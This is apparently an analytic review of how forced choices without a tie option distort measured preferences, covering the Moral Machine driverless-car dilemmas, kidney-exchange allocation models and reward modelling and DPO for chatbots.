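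The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After a session, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could move it to the middle to value both equally. Awad and colleagues analysed the final slider positions for 585,531 users who had moved at least one.

On the sliders, users leaned towards saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally, which matched the strong effects in the dilemmas. Equality was not the most common answer for any of these four dimensions, but it was for the four with weak effects (staying on course, and sparing pedestrians, the fit and women). The results clearly disagreed only on social status, where users had spared higher-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted to treat both groups equally on the sliders. Awad and colleagues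 think the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

The website set each slider's starting position to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices she had just made. Suppose a user wanted age ignored but had spared the child in both of her age dilemmas because she had to spare someone. Her slider would probably start towards the baby, and moving it to the middle would contradict her answers. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that a wish to be consistent influenced the results. Users may also have moved a slider in the right direction but not far enough.

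Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sliders that users had moved, and found the same pattern. This check excludes people who ignored a slider, but not people who adjusted it too little. The sliders are therefore weak evidence that most users wanted age to count. They are better evidence about social status, because users rejected a starting point that tended to favour people of higher status. The researchers could have measured how much the starting point mattered by starting a random half of the sliders in the middle.

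### Could people have voted to ignore age?

In their reply, Awad and colleagues also argued that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Every dilemma involved at least two dimensions, so these people could always base their choices on another dimension. If millions of people had done this, Awad and colleagues argued, the experiment would have found no preference based on age.

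The first part of this argument is correct. For example, a visitor could always let the car stay on course. Because the website randomly decided which group was in the car's path, she would spare the young and the old equally often, and her answers would add nothing to the effect of age. Flipping a coin would give the same result on average.

The Moral Machine's age effect would disappear only if nearly everyone ignored age, or if the people who favoured the old balanced those who favoured the young. Suppose 51 percent of decisions ignore age, and so spare each group half the time, while the other 49 percent always spare the young. The young then survive in 74.5 percent of dilemmas and the old in 25.5 percent, which gives the reported effect of 49 points. If visitors each made about the same number of decisions, more than a million of them could have ignored age every time and the published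 figure would still be 49 points.

The same calculation gives the maximum share of decisions that could have been unaffected by each personal feature. If the effect is 12 points, the feature must have affected at least 12 percent of decisions, so at most 88 percent can have been unaffected. The table compares these maximums with the answers in Bigman and Gray's second study.

| Feature | Effect in the Moral Machine | Most decisions that could have ignored it | People who wanted it ignored in the second study |
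|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 49 points | 51% | 61% |
| Social status | 35 points | 65% | 85% |
| Fitness | 16 points | 84% | 89% |
| Gender | 12 points | 88% | 93% |

The two sets of results conflict much less than they appear to. Both are compatible with a large majority wanting cars to ignore gender and fitness, because the remaining minority can produce an AMCE of 12 or 16 points by itself. The participants came from very different populations, which may explain the smaller gaps in the table. The largest gap, 20 points, is for social status, where the sliders also disagreed with the dilemmas.

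These are upper limits, and the data do not show how many visitors ignored each feature. Those who ignored age had to follow some other rule, and the experiment recorded that rule as a preference. If they always let the car stay on course, for instance, they added to the measured preference for inaction. That preference was only 6 points, so few people can have followed this rule consistently unless many others preferred the car to swerve.

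### Ignoring personal features still leaves a choice

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman argue that what most people want should be called "impartiality", a term they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, rather than "equality". A choice is impartial with respect to gender if gender has no influence on it. But a car that ignores gender must still hit someone, and impartiality does not determine how it should choose.

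Suppose a woman is in the car's path and the car can save her only by swerving into a man. A car that always stays on course kills the woman, and a car that chooses at random gives each an even chance of survival. A third car alternates, killing a woman in one such accident and a man in the next. All three are impartial, but the first does not give the woman an equal chance of survival, so people who agree that cars should treat men and women equally may still disagree about whether the first car does.

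The rules can also be combined. Suppose a car will kill both a mother and her child if it drives straight ahead, but only one of them if it swerves to either side. A random choice among the three paths might kill both when one could have been saved. The car could first exclude any path that kills more people than necessary and then choose at random between the two that remain.

In 2023, the researchers gave 102 people dilemmas between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. Participants answered three versions of each dilemma, in which the third option was to do nothing, to choose at random or to alternate. Averaged over the dilemmas, 76 percent chose the third option when it was to do nothing, 67 percent when it was to choose at random and 61 percent when it was to alternate.

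No question offered two of these rules together, so the results don't show directly which rule people would choose from a full list. People may also choose inaction for reasons unrelated to impartiality. The researchers note that it spares them from deliberately deciding to kill someone. Someone who thinks swerving into a person is worse than failing to swerve would choose inaction even if she had no objection to considering age or status.

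In the Moral Machine, by contrast, staying on course had the weakest effect of all. Visitors could choose it every time, but each picture presented it as the death of particular characters and never as a general rule. People may accept inaction as a rule and still not think of applying it when asked to choose between a baby and a pensioner.

The type of victim mattered more than the rule. Participants chose an impartial rule 90 percent of the time for gender, 74 percent for status and 41 percent for age, where all the other answers favoured saving the child. Support for ignoring age fell from 77 percent when people could ask for equal treatment, to 61 percent when the option was worded in terms of killing, to 41 percent when it specified exactly what the car would do. The three studies used different participants, and the last had only 102, so its figure could easily be off by nearly ten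 points. Even so, some people who like the idea of ignoring age may be unwilling to flip a coin between a child and an elderly person.

Other researchers have reported support for random choice. Paulo and his co-authors describe work by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara (2021), who found that people were morally outraged by cars programmed to deliberately kill members of a particular group, even when the program favoured the group they preferred to save. Cars that chose at random provoked less outrage. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) also found that people preferred random outcomes, including when their decisions affected payment.

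De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness to the choices in the Moral Machine. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest instead that people accept randomness because it is impartial, not because they find it attractive in itself. Their results fit this explanation, since most participants also accepted inaction and alternation. A study that measured outrage at all three rules would test this explanation more directly.

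### The German rules

Before the Moral Machine's results appeared, Germany's transport ministry had asked experts to consider these questions. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which included lawyers, philosophers and engineers, proposed 20 rules. One puts human life before animals and property. Another strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, in an unavoidable accident.

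The same rule prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciles these positions by arguing that when engineers write the program, nobody knows who will be in an accident, so a program that reduces everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those it later fails to save. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the overall risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. A program that favoured the young would not be in everyone's interest, because it would increase the risk to people who are already old.

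But the commission also says that a car must not sacrifice one person to save several others. Its members could not agree on what the car should do when all of these people are already in immediate danger and the car can affect only how many die.

Awad and colleagues found that visitors to their site clearly agreed with the German commission's rule on animals but clearly disagreed with its rule on age. They warned policymakers to expect a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. The studies with a third option suggest that the public is divided on age and largely agrees with the commission on gender, fitness and status.

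### What a car's designer could take from this

Driverless cars already operate in some American cities, as *Goodness behind a wheel* notes, and their designers must specify at least some of what the cars do in an accident. They have good reason to make the cars ignore gender, fitness and social status. Majorities of about 74 to 98 percent rejected these distinctions when they had the option to treat lives equally, and Bigman and Gray point out that ignoring such features is also closer to what current cars can do. The Moral Machine's large effect for social status should not change this, since its own users rejected that preference when they answered using sliders.

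Reducing the number of deaths has broad support in every format. People chose it in 99.6 percent of forced answers and in 81.6 percent of answers when they had the reworded third option. These results do not settle whether a car may swerve into one person to save several, because Bigman and Gray asked separately about the number of deaths and about swerving.

Preferences about age are much harder to determine. Depending on the wording, between 22 and 59 percent of people wanted to save the young when they could choose something else. A designer can't infer from the Moral Machine that most people want cars programmed to save the young, or from Bigman and Gray that most people would accept a child's death under an impartial rule. The German commission's prohibition is based on an argument about individual rights, so a new survey would not necessarily overturn it.

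Designers also should not simply adopt the strongest preferences. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out that the order of preferences varies by region. In the Moral Machine's Eastern group of countries, obeying the law mattered more than being young. In its Southern group, which includes Latin America, high status mattered almost as much as youth. A manufacturer that programmed the three or four strongest preferences in each region could end up selling cars that protect the rich.

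The philosopher John Harris rejects the exercise, which Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair report he compares to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. They reply that public preferences can inform lawmaking without deciding it, but agree that lawmakers must be able to overrule a majority that wants to sacrifice a minority. Awad and colleagues also make the more modest claim that people may refuse to buy driverless cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they find the rules unacceptable.

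To learn what people would accept, a manufacturer should ask about complete rules. It could ask people to compare a car that minimises deaths and stays on course if the numbers are equal with one that chooses at random in a tie and another that spares the youngest. People should also be able to say that two cars are equally acceptable. The Moral Machine's scenarios assumed that the car could identify everyone and predict who would die with certainty, so the survey should also describe how each car would behave when its information is uncertain.

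## Kidney allocation: the same questions with and without a coin flip

Someone who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors, so that each patient gets a kidney from another patient's donor. Several countries use algorithms to arrange the trades. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used forced choices to decide which patients such an algorithm should favour.

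### Weights in a matching algorithm

The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy should take into account. They kept the three most popular and gave each two values: age (30 or 70 years old), drinking before diagnosis (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day), and other major health problems (none or skin cancer in remission).

These values combine to give eight patients. Another 289 people chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs and could not record a tie. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model and gave each patient a strength, exp(u), scaled so that the highest is 1. The young, healthy, light drinker has a strength of 1, the same patient with skin cancer has 0.24, and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer has 0.003.

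Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. If several sets of trades reach that number, it chooses the set whose patients have the highest total strength. The researchers kept the strengths out of the first step because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients. The answers therefore couldn't show whether two patients with weaker claims should come before one with a stronger claim.

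In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 percent of pairs found a match whether or not the matching used the strengths. When it did, the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as pairs whose patient has type O.

The researchers then replaced the strengths with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. The matches therefore depend heavily on the order of the patients and very little on the gaps between their strengths. Tie-breaking picks that make a gap too wide have little effect, but if people have no preference between two kinds of patient and their picks lean slightly towards one, the algorithm will favour that kind whenever the two compete for a transplant.

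The eight patients differ by 40 years of age or by more than a hundred drinks a month, so many of the picks probably reflect real preferences. The risk of mistaking a forced pick for a preference is greater when patients differ only slightly. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using the strengths in a real exchange.

### Fifteen questions, asked two ways

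McElfresh and colleagues, who included all four of Freedman's co-authors, later tested what happens when people can decline to choose. In Study 1, two groups of Americans saw the same 15 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while the other group of 62 could also choose to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

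On every question, the same patient got more picks in both groups. The table adds up the picks for these majority patients.

| Answers | Picks for majority patients | Picks for the others | Majority share | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 751 | 149 | 83.4% | 1.62 |
| Coin flip allowed, 275 flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% | 2.06 |
| Coin flip allowed, 275 flips halved | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% | 1.22 |

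Neither treatment of the flips reproduces the forced result. In the group that could flip, 62.5 percent of answers were for the majority patient and 29.6 percent were flips. Putting these shares into f = s_A + t·s_0 gives

0.834 = 0.625 + t × 0.296, so t ≈ 0.71.

About 71 percent of the answers that would have been coin flips therefore went to the majority patient when people had to pick. Dropping the flips assumes this figure is 89 percent, and splitting them evenly between the two patients assumes it is 50 percent. The calculation relies on the two groups having the same views. It also counts everyone who chose the coin flip as having no preference, although some may have slightly preferred one patient and still thought a lottery fairer.

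McElfresh and colleagues rejected both treatments with chi-square tests (p < 0.01). The tests treat the 900 forced answers as independent, but each person gave 15 of them. By a rough calculation, an average correlation of about 0.1 among each person's answers would be enough to make the difference between the forced answers and the dropped-flip answers non-significant at the 5 percent level.

The tie-breaking share also seems to vary between questions.

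| Question | Majority patient | Other patient | Flips | Forced split | Implied t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 26 | 38–22 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 54–6 | 0.97 |
| 13 | 29 | 4 | 29 | 55–5 | 0.96 |
| All 15 | 581 | 74 | 275 | 751–149 | 0.71 |

(The published table gives 2 flips for question 1, but only 26 agrees with the size of the group and the total of 275.)

On question 10, nearly everyone who would have flipped a coin seems to have picked the majority patient when forced. The gap was 2.20 when people had to pick a patient, compared with 1.48 among those who picked one when they could have flipped. On question 1, forcing narrowed the gap from 1.82 to 0.55. With about 60 people in each group, chance could explain much of this variation, but it is still a reason not to correct every question with the average of 0.71.

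### One more drink

The earlier example of a one-drink difference comes from McElfresh and colleagues. Their two patients are identical except that A has three drinks a week and B has four. People overwhelmingly picked A when forced to pick a patient, but mostly preferred a coin flip when they could choose one. The researchers therefore suggest that the forced format is biased against B and anyone else who drinks more than average.

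The paper reports no counts for this pair. Question 10 in Study 1 shows how large the change can be. It is the only question in that study that more than half of the group answered with a coin flip. The patient favored by the majority received 90 percent of answers when people had to choose, but only 35 percent when they could flip.

It is also unclear how much extra drinking people thought they were judging. The article describes drinks per week, but its appendix quotes the label on the survey screen as "drinks per day prediagnosis". One extra drink a day could make a medical difference that one a week would not, so some people may have had a better reason to pick A than the example suggests. That would not explain why most of them preferred a coin flip when it was available.

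An algorithm like Freedman's would turn the forced answers into a firm rule. If two sets of trades were equally large and differed only in whether A or B got a kidney, A would get it every time. A random choice would be closer to what most people asked for.

The coin-flip answers do not show why people wanted a random choice. McElfresh and colleagues mention that people may consider it fair, or may want to avoid a difficult decision or personal responsibility for it. Someone who only wants to avoid responsibility might not object if a hospital took drinking into account.

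### Five models of a coin flip

To investigate the reasons, the researchers wrote five models of when a person would flip. Each assigns a score to picking A, picking B and flipping a coin. The model adds random noise to each score, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. With the same kind of noise as in the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities are

P(answer) = exp(score of that answer) / sum of exp(score) over all three answers.

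The models differ in their scores. The researchers estimate the threshold λ from the answers. The score for picking B is the same as the score for picking A with the two patients swapped.

| Model | When the person tends to flip | Score for picking A | Score for flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The claims are close | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Large difference | The claims are far apart | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × \|u(A) − u(B)\| − λ |
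| Both poor | Neither claim is strong | u(A) | λ |
| Both good | Both claims are strong | u(A) | 2 × min(u(A), u(B)) − λ |
| No dominance | Neither patient is better on every attribute | A's smallest advantage on any attribute | λ |

The small-difference model is Davidson's tie model with a different unit for utility. It predicts fewer coin flips as the gap between two patients grows, while the large-difference model predicts more. McElfresh and colleagues included the large-difference model only for completeness, since it seems odd to flip a coin when one claim is much stronger. If λ is 0.5 in both models, increasing the gap from 0.4 to 1.5 lowers the share of flips from 43 to 26 percent in the small-difference model and raises it from 38 to 72 percent in the large-difference model.

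In the both-poor and both-good models, attributes that the patients share can affect the answer. A person might flip more often between two 30-year-olds than between two 70-year-olds, or less often, even if the gap in utility is the same. In the both-good model, two strong claims don't guarantee a flip. Without noise, the person flips only if the weaker claim exceeds λ by at least as much as the stronger claim exceeds the weaker one.

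The no-dominance model represents conflict between attributes, such as when A is younger but B has more dependants. For A to win, it has the demanding requirement that A be better than B on every attribute by at least λ. If people favour younger patients, lighter drinkers and parents, and the researcher draws the attributes at random as in Study 2, one patient is strictly better on all three in only about 13 percent of pairs. A negative λ relaxes the requirement by letting a patient win despite a small disadvantage.

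### What an undecided person does without the coin

McElfresh and colleagues assume that an undecided person who has to pick either reconsiders, with probability q, or chooses at random. They model reconsidering as drawing new answers from the same model until one of them is a pick.

Let p_A, p_B and p_0 be the probabilities of picking A, picking B and flipping when all three are allowed. The verbal description then gives

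P(A when forced) = p_A + p_0 × [q × p_A / (p_A + p_B) + (1 − q) × ½].

The part in square brackets is the tie-breaking share, t. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the formula rearranges to

P(A when forced) = q × p_A / (p_A + p_B) + (1 − q) × (p_A + ½ × p_0).

When q is 1, this gives the same result as dropping the flips, and when q is 0, the same result as halving them. The equation published by McElfresh and colleagues has q and 1 − q swapped, which contradicts their text and flowchart. The swap doesn't affect how well the models fit, because they searched all values of q between 0 and 1. But if their software used the published equation, their estimates of q are really estimates of 1 − q.

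The account fits the 15 questions in Study 1 overall when q is about 0.54. It fits question 10 less well, where the majority patient received 90 percent of forced picks and the account allows at most 81 percent (22 out of 27). Chance could explain a difference of this size, as could a cue that sways only undecided people, which the account leaves out.

### Fitting the models to individuals

Each person in Study 2 saw 40 pairs of patients with random ages from 25 to 70, up to two dependants and between one and five drinks. After excluding people who gave a kidney to a patient described as already dead, the researchers had 132 people in the forced group and 132 in the group that could flip a coin. They then dropped 26 people from the second group for never flipping.

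The researchers fitted every model separately to each person, using a weighted sum of the three attributes as the utility. They used half of each person's answers to fit the model and the other half to test it. For comparison, they also fitted a plain logit, a rule that answers at random and a small neural network.

The test score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the person's actual answers. A perfect score is 0. Guessing scores −0.69 with two possible answers and −1.10 with three. The table shows the median score and the number of people for whom each model did best.

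| Model | Best for, with coin flip | Median score | Best for, forced | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Large difference | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Both poor | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Both good | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| No dominance | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Plain logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random answers | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
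| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

No model did best for everyone. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people differ in how they decide, and that some flip coins for reasons other than closeness. This is plausible, but each person's test had only 20 answers. If one model scores 0.05 better per answer than another, the 20 answers are only 2.7 times as probable under the better model. Even if everyone flipped coins for the same reason, different models would do best for different people by chance.

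The neural network had a median score of −0.04 on the answers used to fit it, but −1.15 on the test answers that included coin flips, which is worse than guessing. It had largely memorised the answers used to fit it because there were so few per person.

The researchers also fitted models to groups, using 100 people's answers to predict those of a wider population that could flip coins. A single small-difference model scored −0.87. Choosing one of the 100 at random and using that person's own model scored −0.94. Individual models can in principle represent disagreement that a single model misses, but here that benefit was apparently smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating each one from 20 answers.

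### Why opposite models fit equally well

On forced answers, the small-difference and large-difference models have the same median scores, −0.44 on the answers used for fitting and −0.47 on the test answers. But they make opposite predictions about when people would flip a coin.

If undecided people always reconsider (q = 1), the score for flipping has no effect on forced answers. In both models, the log-odds of picking A are then A's score minus B's:

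(u(A) − u(B)) − (u(B) − u(A)) = 2 × (u(A) − u(B)).

The two models therefore make the same predictions about forced answers in this case. A good fit to those answers cannot show whether people would flip a coin when the claims are close or when they are far apart.

McElfresh and colleagues also note that both models fit forced answers better than the plain logit. They take this as evidence that models of indecision describe people's choices more accurately even when flipping is not allowed. The factor of 2 may explain the better fit more simply. They do not print the formula for their logit, but in the standard version the log-odds equal the gap in utility, not twice the gap. The log-odds in the both-poor and both-good models also equal the gap when people reconsider.

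The factor of two matters because the researchers searched only weights between −1 and 1. Their appendix lists how many random sets of weights they tried for each model and mentions no wider range for the logit. The difference models could therefore reach log-odds twice as large as the logit's. Without that limit, doubling the logit's weights would cancel the factor.

Suppose each attribute runs from 0 to 1 and two patients differ only in dependants, with one patient at 0 and the other, a parent, at 1. The parent's predicted chance of getting the kidney is then at most 73 percent under the logit, compared with up to 88 percent under the difference models. The difference models can therefore predict much better for someone who always picks the parent, whether or not she would choose a coin flip if offered one.

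The test scores on forced answers follow the factor closely. This is also true of the group models, which predicted the answers of either 20 representatives or a wider population.

| Model | Log-odds if people reconsider | Individuals | 20 representatives | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | Twice the gap | −0.47 | −0.48 | −0.53 |
| Large difference | Twice the gap | −0.47 | −0.46 | −0.52 |
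| Both poor | The gap | −0.56 | −0.54 | −0.57 |
| Both good | The gap | −0.55 | −0.54 | −0.57 |
| Plain logit | The gap | −0.55 | −0.54 | −0.56 |

The both-poor and both-good models have the same extra parameters as the difference models, λ and q, but do no better than the logit. The advantage of the difference models therefore probably comes from the limit on the weights, not from anything they capture about indecision. Refitting the logit with weights between −2 and 2 would test this.

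The limit may also help explain a result that puzzled McElfresh and colleagues. The both-good model did best for 22 people who could flip a coin, but for only one who could not. They suggest that people may use this rule only when a coin is available, or that their account of forced answers is wrong. But on forced answers, the both-good model was compared with two models that had twice its range.

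The answers that include coin flips are better evidence about indecision because they record when people flipped. On those answers, the both-good and small-difference models have slightly better median scores than the other models, and the large-difference model does no better than the logit.

### What a weighted sum misses

Except for no dominance, which looks at one attribute at a time, all these models compare patients by a weighted sum of their attributes. Interviews with 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggest that many people do not think about patients in this way. The participants imagined advising a hospital committee and explained their reasoning as they chose between patients. All of them saw the same two difficult pairs, taken from the study in which Boerstler and colleagues found unstable answers. They split 14 to 6 on one pair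 and 12 to 8 on the other.

Half the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it counts every additional dependant equally. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

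Seven participants ignored small differences even in attributes they considered relevant. This resembles the small-difference model, but that model applies its threshold to the total gap in utility. If A is slightly younger, drinks slightly less and has waited slightly longer, these advantages can add up to a clear preference for A in the model, but someone who dismisses each difference separately may have no preference.

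Participants sometimes had different reasons for thinking that drinking or smoking mattered. Some used past behaviour to predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney, while others wanted to hold patients responsible for what they had done. Evidence that a patient had stopped drinking might satisfy the first group but not the second. A single weight on drinks before diagnosis cannot represent this difference.

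Some participants who worried about fairness wanted to give certain attributes little or no weight, or to use them only as tie-breakers. Forced choices can greatly exaggerate the weight of a tie-breaker, as in the earlier example of drinks and lives. Six of the 20 were also unsure of some of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. A coin-flip button would let these people avoid choosing, but it would not reveal what they wanted to know.

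Collecting more answers does not correct a model of the wrong type. Keswani and colleagues studied active learning, a method that picks each new question to be as informative as possible. They simulated respondents who followed small decision trees and fitted linear models to their answers. The method could at best find the linear model closest to the tree, and that model still made relatively many wrong predictions. When the mismatch was large, the chosen questions worked no better than random ones.

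A kidney survey could avoid some of these problems by first asking each person which attributes should count, as the interviewers did. Freedman and colleagues asked a separate group a similar question, then used the most popular attributes for everyone. If a respondent has said that drinking should not count and must then choose between patients who differ only in drinking, the researcher has good reason to treat the choice as a tie-break.

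## Training chatbots on human comparisons: what happens to ties

Companies that build chatbots show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a scale to the picks and use it to train the chatbot. If annotators with no preference follow a shared cue, that cue can shape the chatbot's answers.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

The scale takes the form of a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. The score plays the part of the utility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which fits the network to the comparisons by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one comparison,

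loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−gap)),

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from each score for moving away from the original chatbot, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty.

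Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. For any set of scores, a formula gives the ideal chatbot, the one that best balances high scores against the penalty. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to turn the formula round and calculate the scores from the chatbot itself. The gap between two answers is

gap = β × ln(k),

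where k is the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the chatbot giving the chosen answer rather than the rejected one. If β is 0.1 and k is 20, the gap is 0.30. Developers put this gap into the same loss and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

### A button for ties, and how it disappeared

An early version of the method let annotators record ties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Their annotators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and could pick one clip, call the two equally good or say they couldn't compare them. An "equal" answer entered the loss as half a pick for each clip, and the researchers left out the pairs that people couldn't compare.

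This design roughly separates indifference from incomparability, which few later data sets do. Leaving out incomparable pairs avoids inventing a preference, but the reward model still scores both clips, extrapolating from pairs that people found easier to compare.

Most chatbot data sets don't let annotators record a tie. Liu and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF, a set of more than 160,000 comparisons published by Anthropic. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user wants to do, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The annotator had to mark one of them as better. When other researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.003.

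Some developers discard pairs of answers that are too similar. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 used a four-level scale to rate how much better one answer was than the other. Chen and colleagues quote its developers as saying that they used only pairs rated at the top two levels for DPO and discarded pairs with similar responses. Qwen2's developers generated several answers to each prompt and kept only those their reward model scored highest and lowest.

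### Why a forced label separates equal answers

Suppose two equally good answers start with the same score. The gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the other's, is 0, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the gap grows to 2, the loss falls to 0.13, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The strength of this push is 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and 0.12 when it is 2. It never reaches zero, so a single forced label keeps pushing the scores apart unless something else in the data or the training stops it.

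With a half-and-half label, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible picks. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the scores toward each other.

A large data set can reduce the effect of forced labels. Most pairs appear only once, but the same network scores all of them, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. For example, if annotators break ties at random, answers with a friendly opening win about as many tied comparisons as they lose. The effects of those labels on how the network scores friendly openings then largely cancel out, although a big enough network may still memorise individual labels.

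The pushes do not cancel if annotators rely on the same cue. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally good answers 80 percent of the time. The pushes then balance only when the longer answer scores ln(80/20) = 1.39 higher, and more labels of the same kind only make this estimate more precise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a bias towards length among the limitations of Bradley–Terry reward models. It explains that a longer answer is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. That would be a real preference rather than a way of breaking ties, but forced labels look the same in both cases.

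Training the chatbot can then greatly magnify a small lean. In Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of DPO, training raises the odds among annotators to the power 1/β and multiplies the chatbot's original odds by the result.

| Split among annotators | Factor when β = 1 | Factor when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 | 1 |
| 55–45 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 60–40 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80–20 | 4 | about 1 million |

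Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1 in all their DPO experiments. At that setting, if a chatbot originally gave two answers equally often and people chose the longer one 80% of the time, training would in theory make the chatbot give the longer one almost every time. Real training only approximates this result, but it moves the chatbot in the same direction.

### Training with ties

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep the ties. They used a language model to generate 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They ran similar tests on French translation and on summaries of online posts.

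The baseline was plain DPO trained only on clear pairs. Adding the tied pairs, with the very slightly better version labelled as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. This supports the common practice of discarding ties if the only alternative is to force a label on them. The researchers then replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's. These versions performed about as well as the baseline while staying closer to the original language model.

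The table shows how well each version distinguished clear pairs from ties in new Chinese translations, with β at 0.1. The last column is the standard deviation of the score gap on tied pairs, ideally close to zero.

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly | Spread of gaps on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, ties added with a forced winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
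| DPO with Rao–Kupper, ties added | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |
| DPO with Davidson, ties added | 79.6% | 67.9% | 2.0 |

(The first three rows use Rao and Kupper's formula to classify the pairs, and the last uses Davidson's.)

The first row shows that discarding ties doesn't stop a model from treating equal answers as unequal. The model trained only on clear pairs gave most ties a probability close to 0 or 1, as if one version were certainly better. The forced labels in the second row had a milder effect. The winners in those pairs differed only slightly from the losers on the automatic measure, so the labels were probably close to random and their effects on the model mostly cancelled out.

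The responses in these ties were also close in quality by construction, as both tie models assume. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models would work when human annotators declare ties for other reasons.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct forced labels without collecting any ties. They assumed that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model and break ties at random. Random tie-breaking makes the fitted gaps between answers too small, so they adjusted the loss to widen them. A small language model trained on HH-RLHF matched 53.3 percent of the test labels with plain DPO and 60.4 percent with the correction at the best of three settings. They used that setting to train a larger model, and two other language models judged its answers against those of plain DPO. The corrected model won 55.8 percent of the decided comparisons according to one judge and 53.7 percent according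 to the other.

The correction could make the estimate worse if annotators follow a cue such as answer length. Suppose the gap of 1.39 in the earlier example comes entirely from a habit of picking the longer answer. The right gap is then zero, but the correction at its best setting, which assumes that equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time, would increase it to 2.11.

Liu and colleagues also wanted to train on real ties, but they say human data sets with ties are scarce, so they asked two language models, Llama and Qwen, whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5 percent of the data) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2 percent). Ties this rare would hardly affect training on the full set, so the researchers built smaller sets with a higher share of them. DPO with a tie term beat plain DPO by more as that share rose, and it won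 clearly when every pair was a tie. The all-ties set is an easy test, though, because it gives plain DPO almost nothing useful to learn.

### Grades and half labels

Developers can also keep ties by returning to half-and-half labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend these labels to finer grades, so that "slightly better" might count as three-quarters of a pick for one answer and a quarter for the other. They object that tie models add a setting developers must tune, and that a reward model only has to capture which answers people generally favour, not how often they tie.

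In the first experiment, a large reward model supplied the labels. A small network trained with two possible labels picked the better answer 76.7 percent of the time on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy rose to 80.2 percent with three labels and 81.0 percent with five. A second network improved from 82.4 to 85.8 percent with three labels and gained almost nothing more from five.

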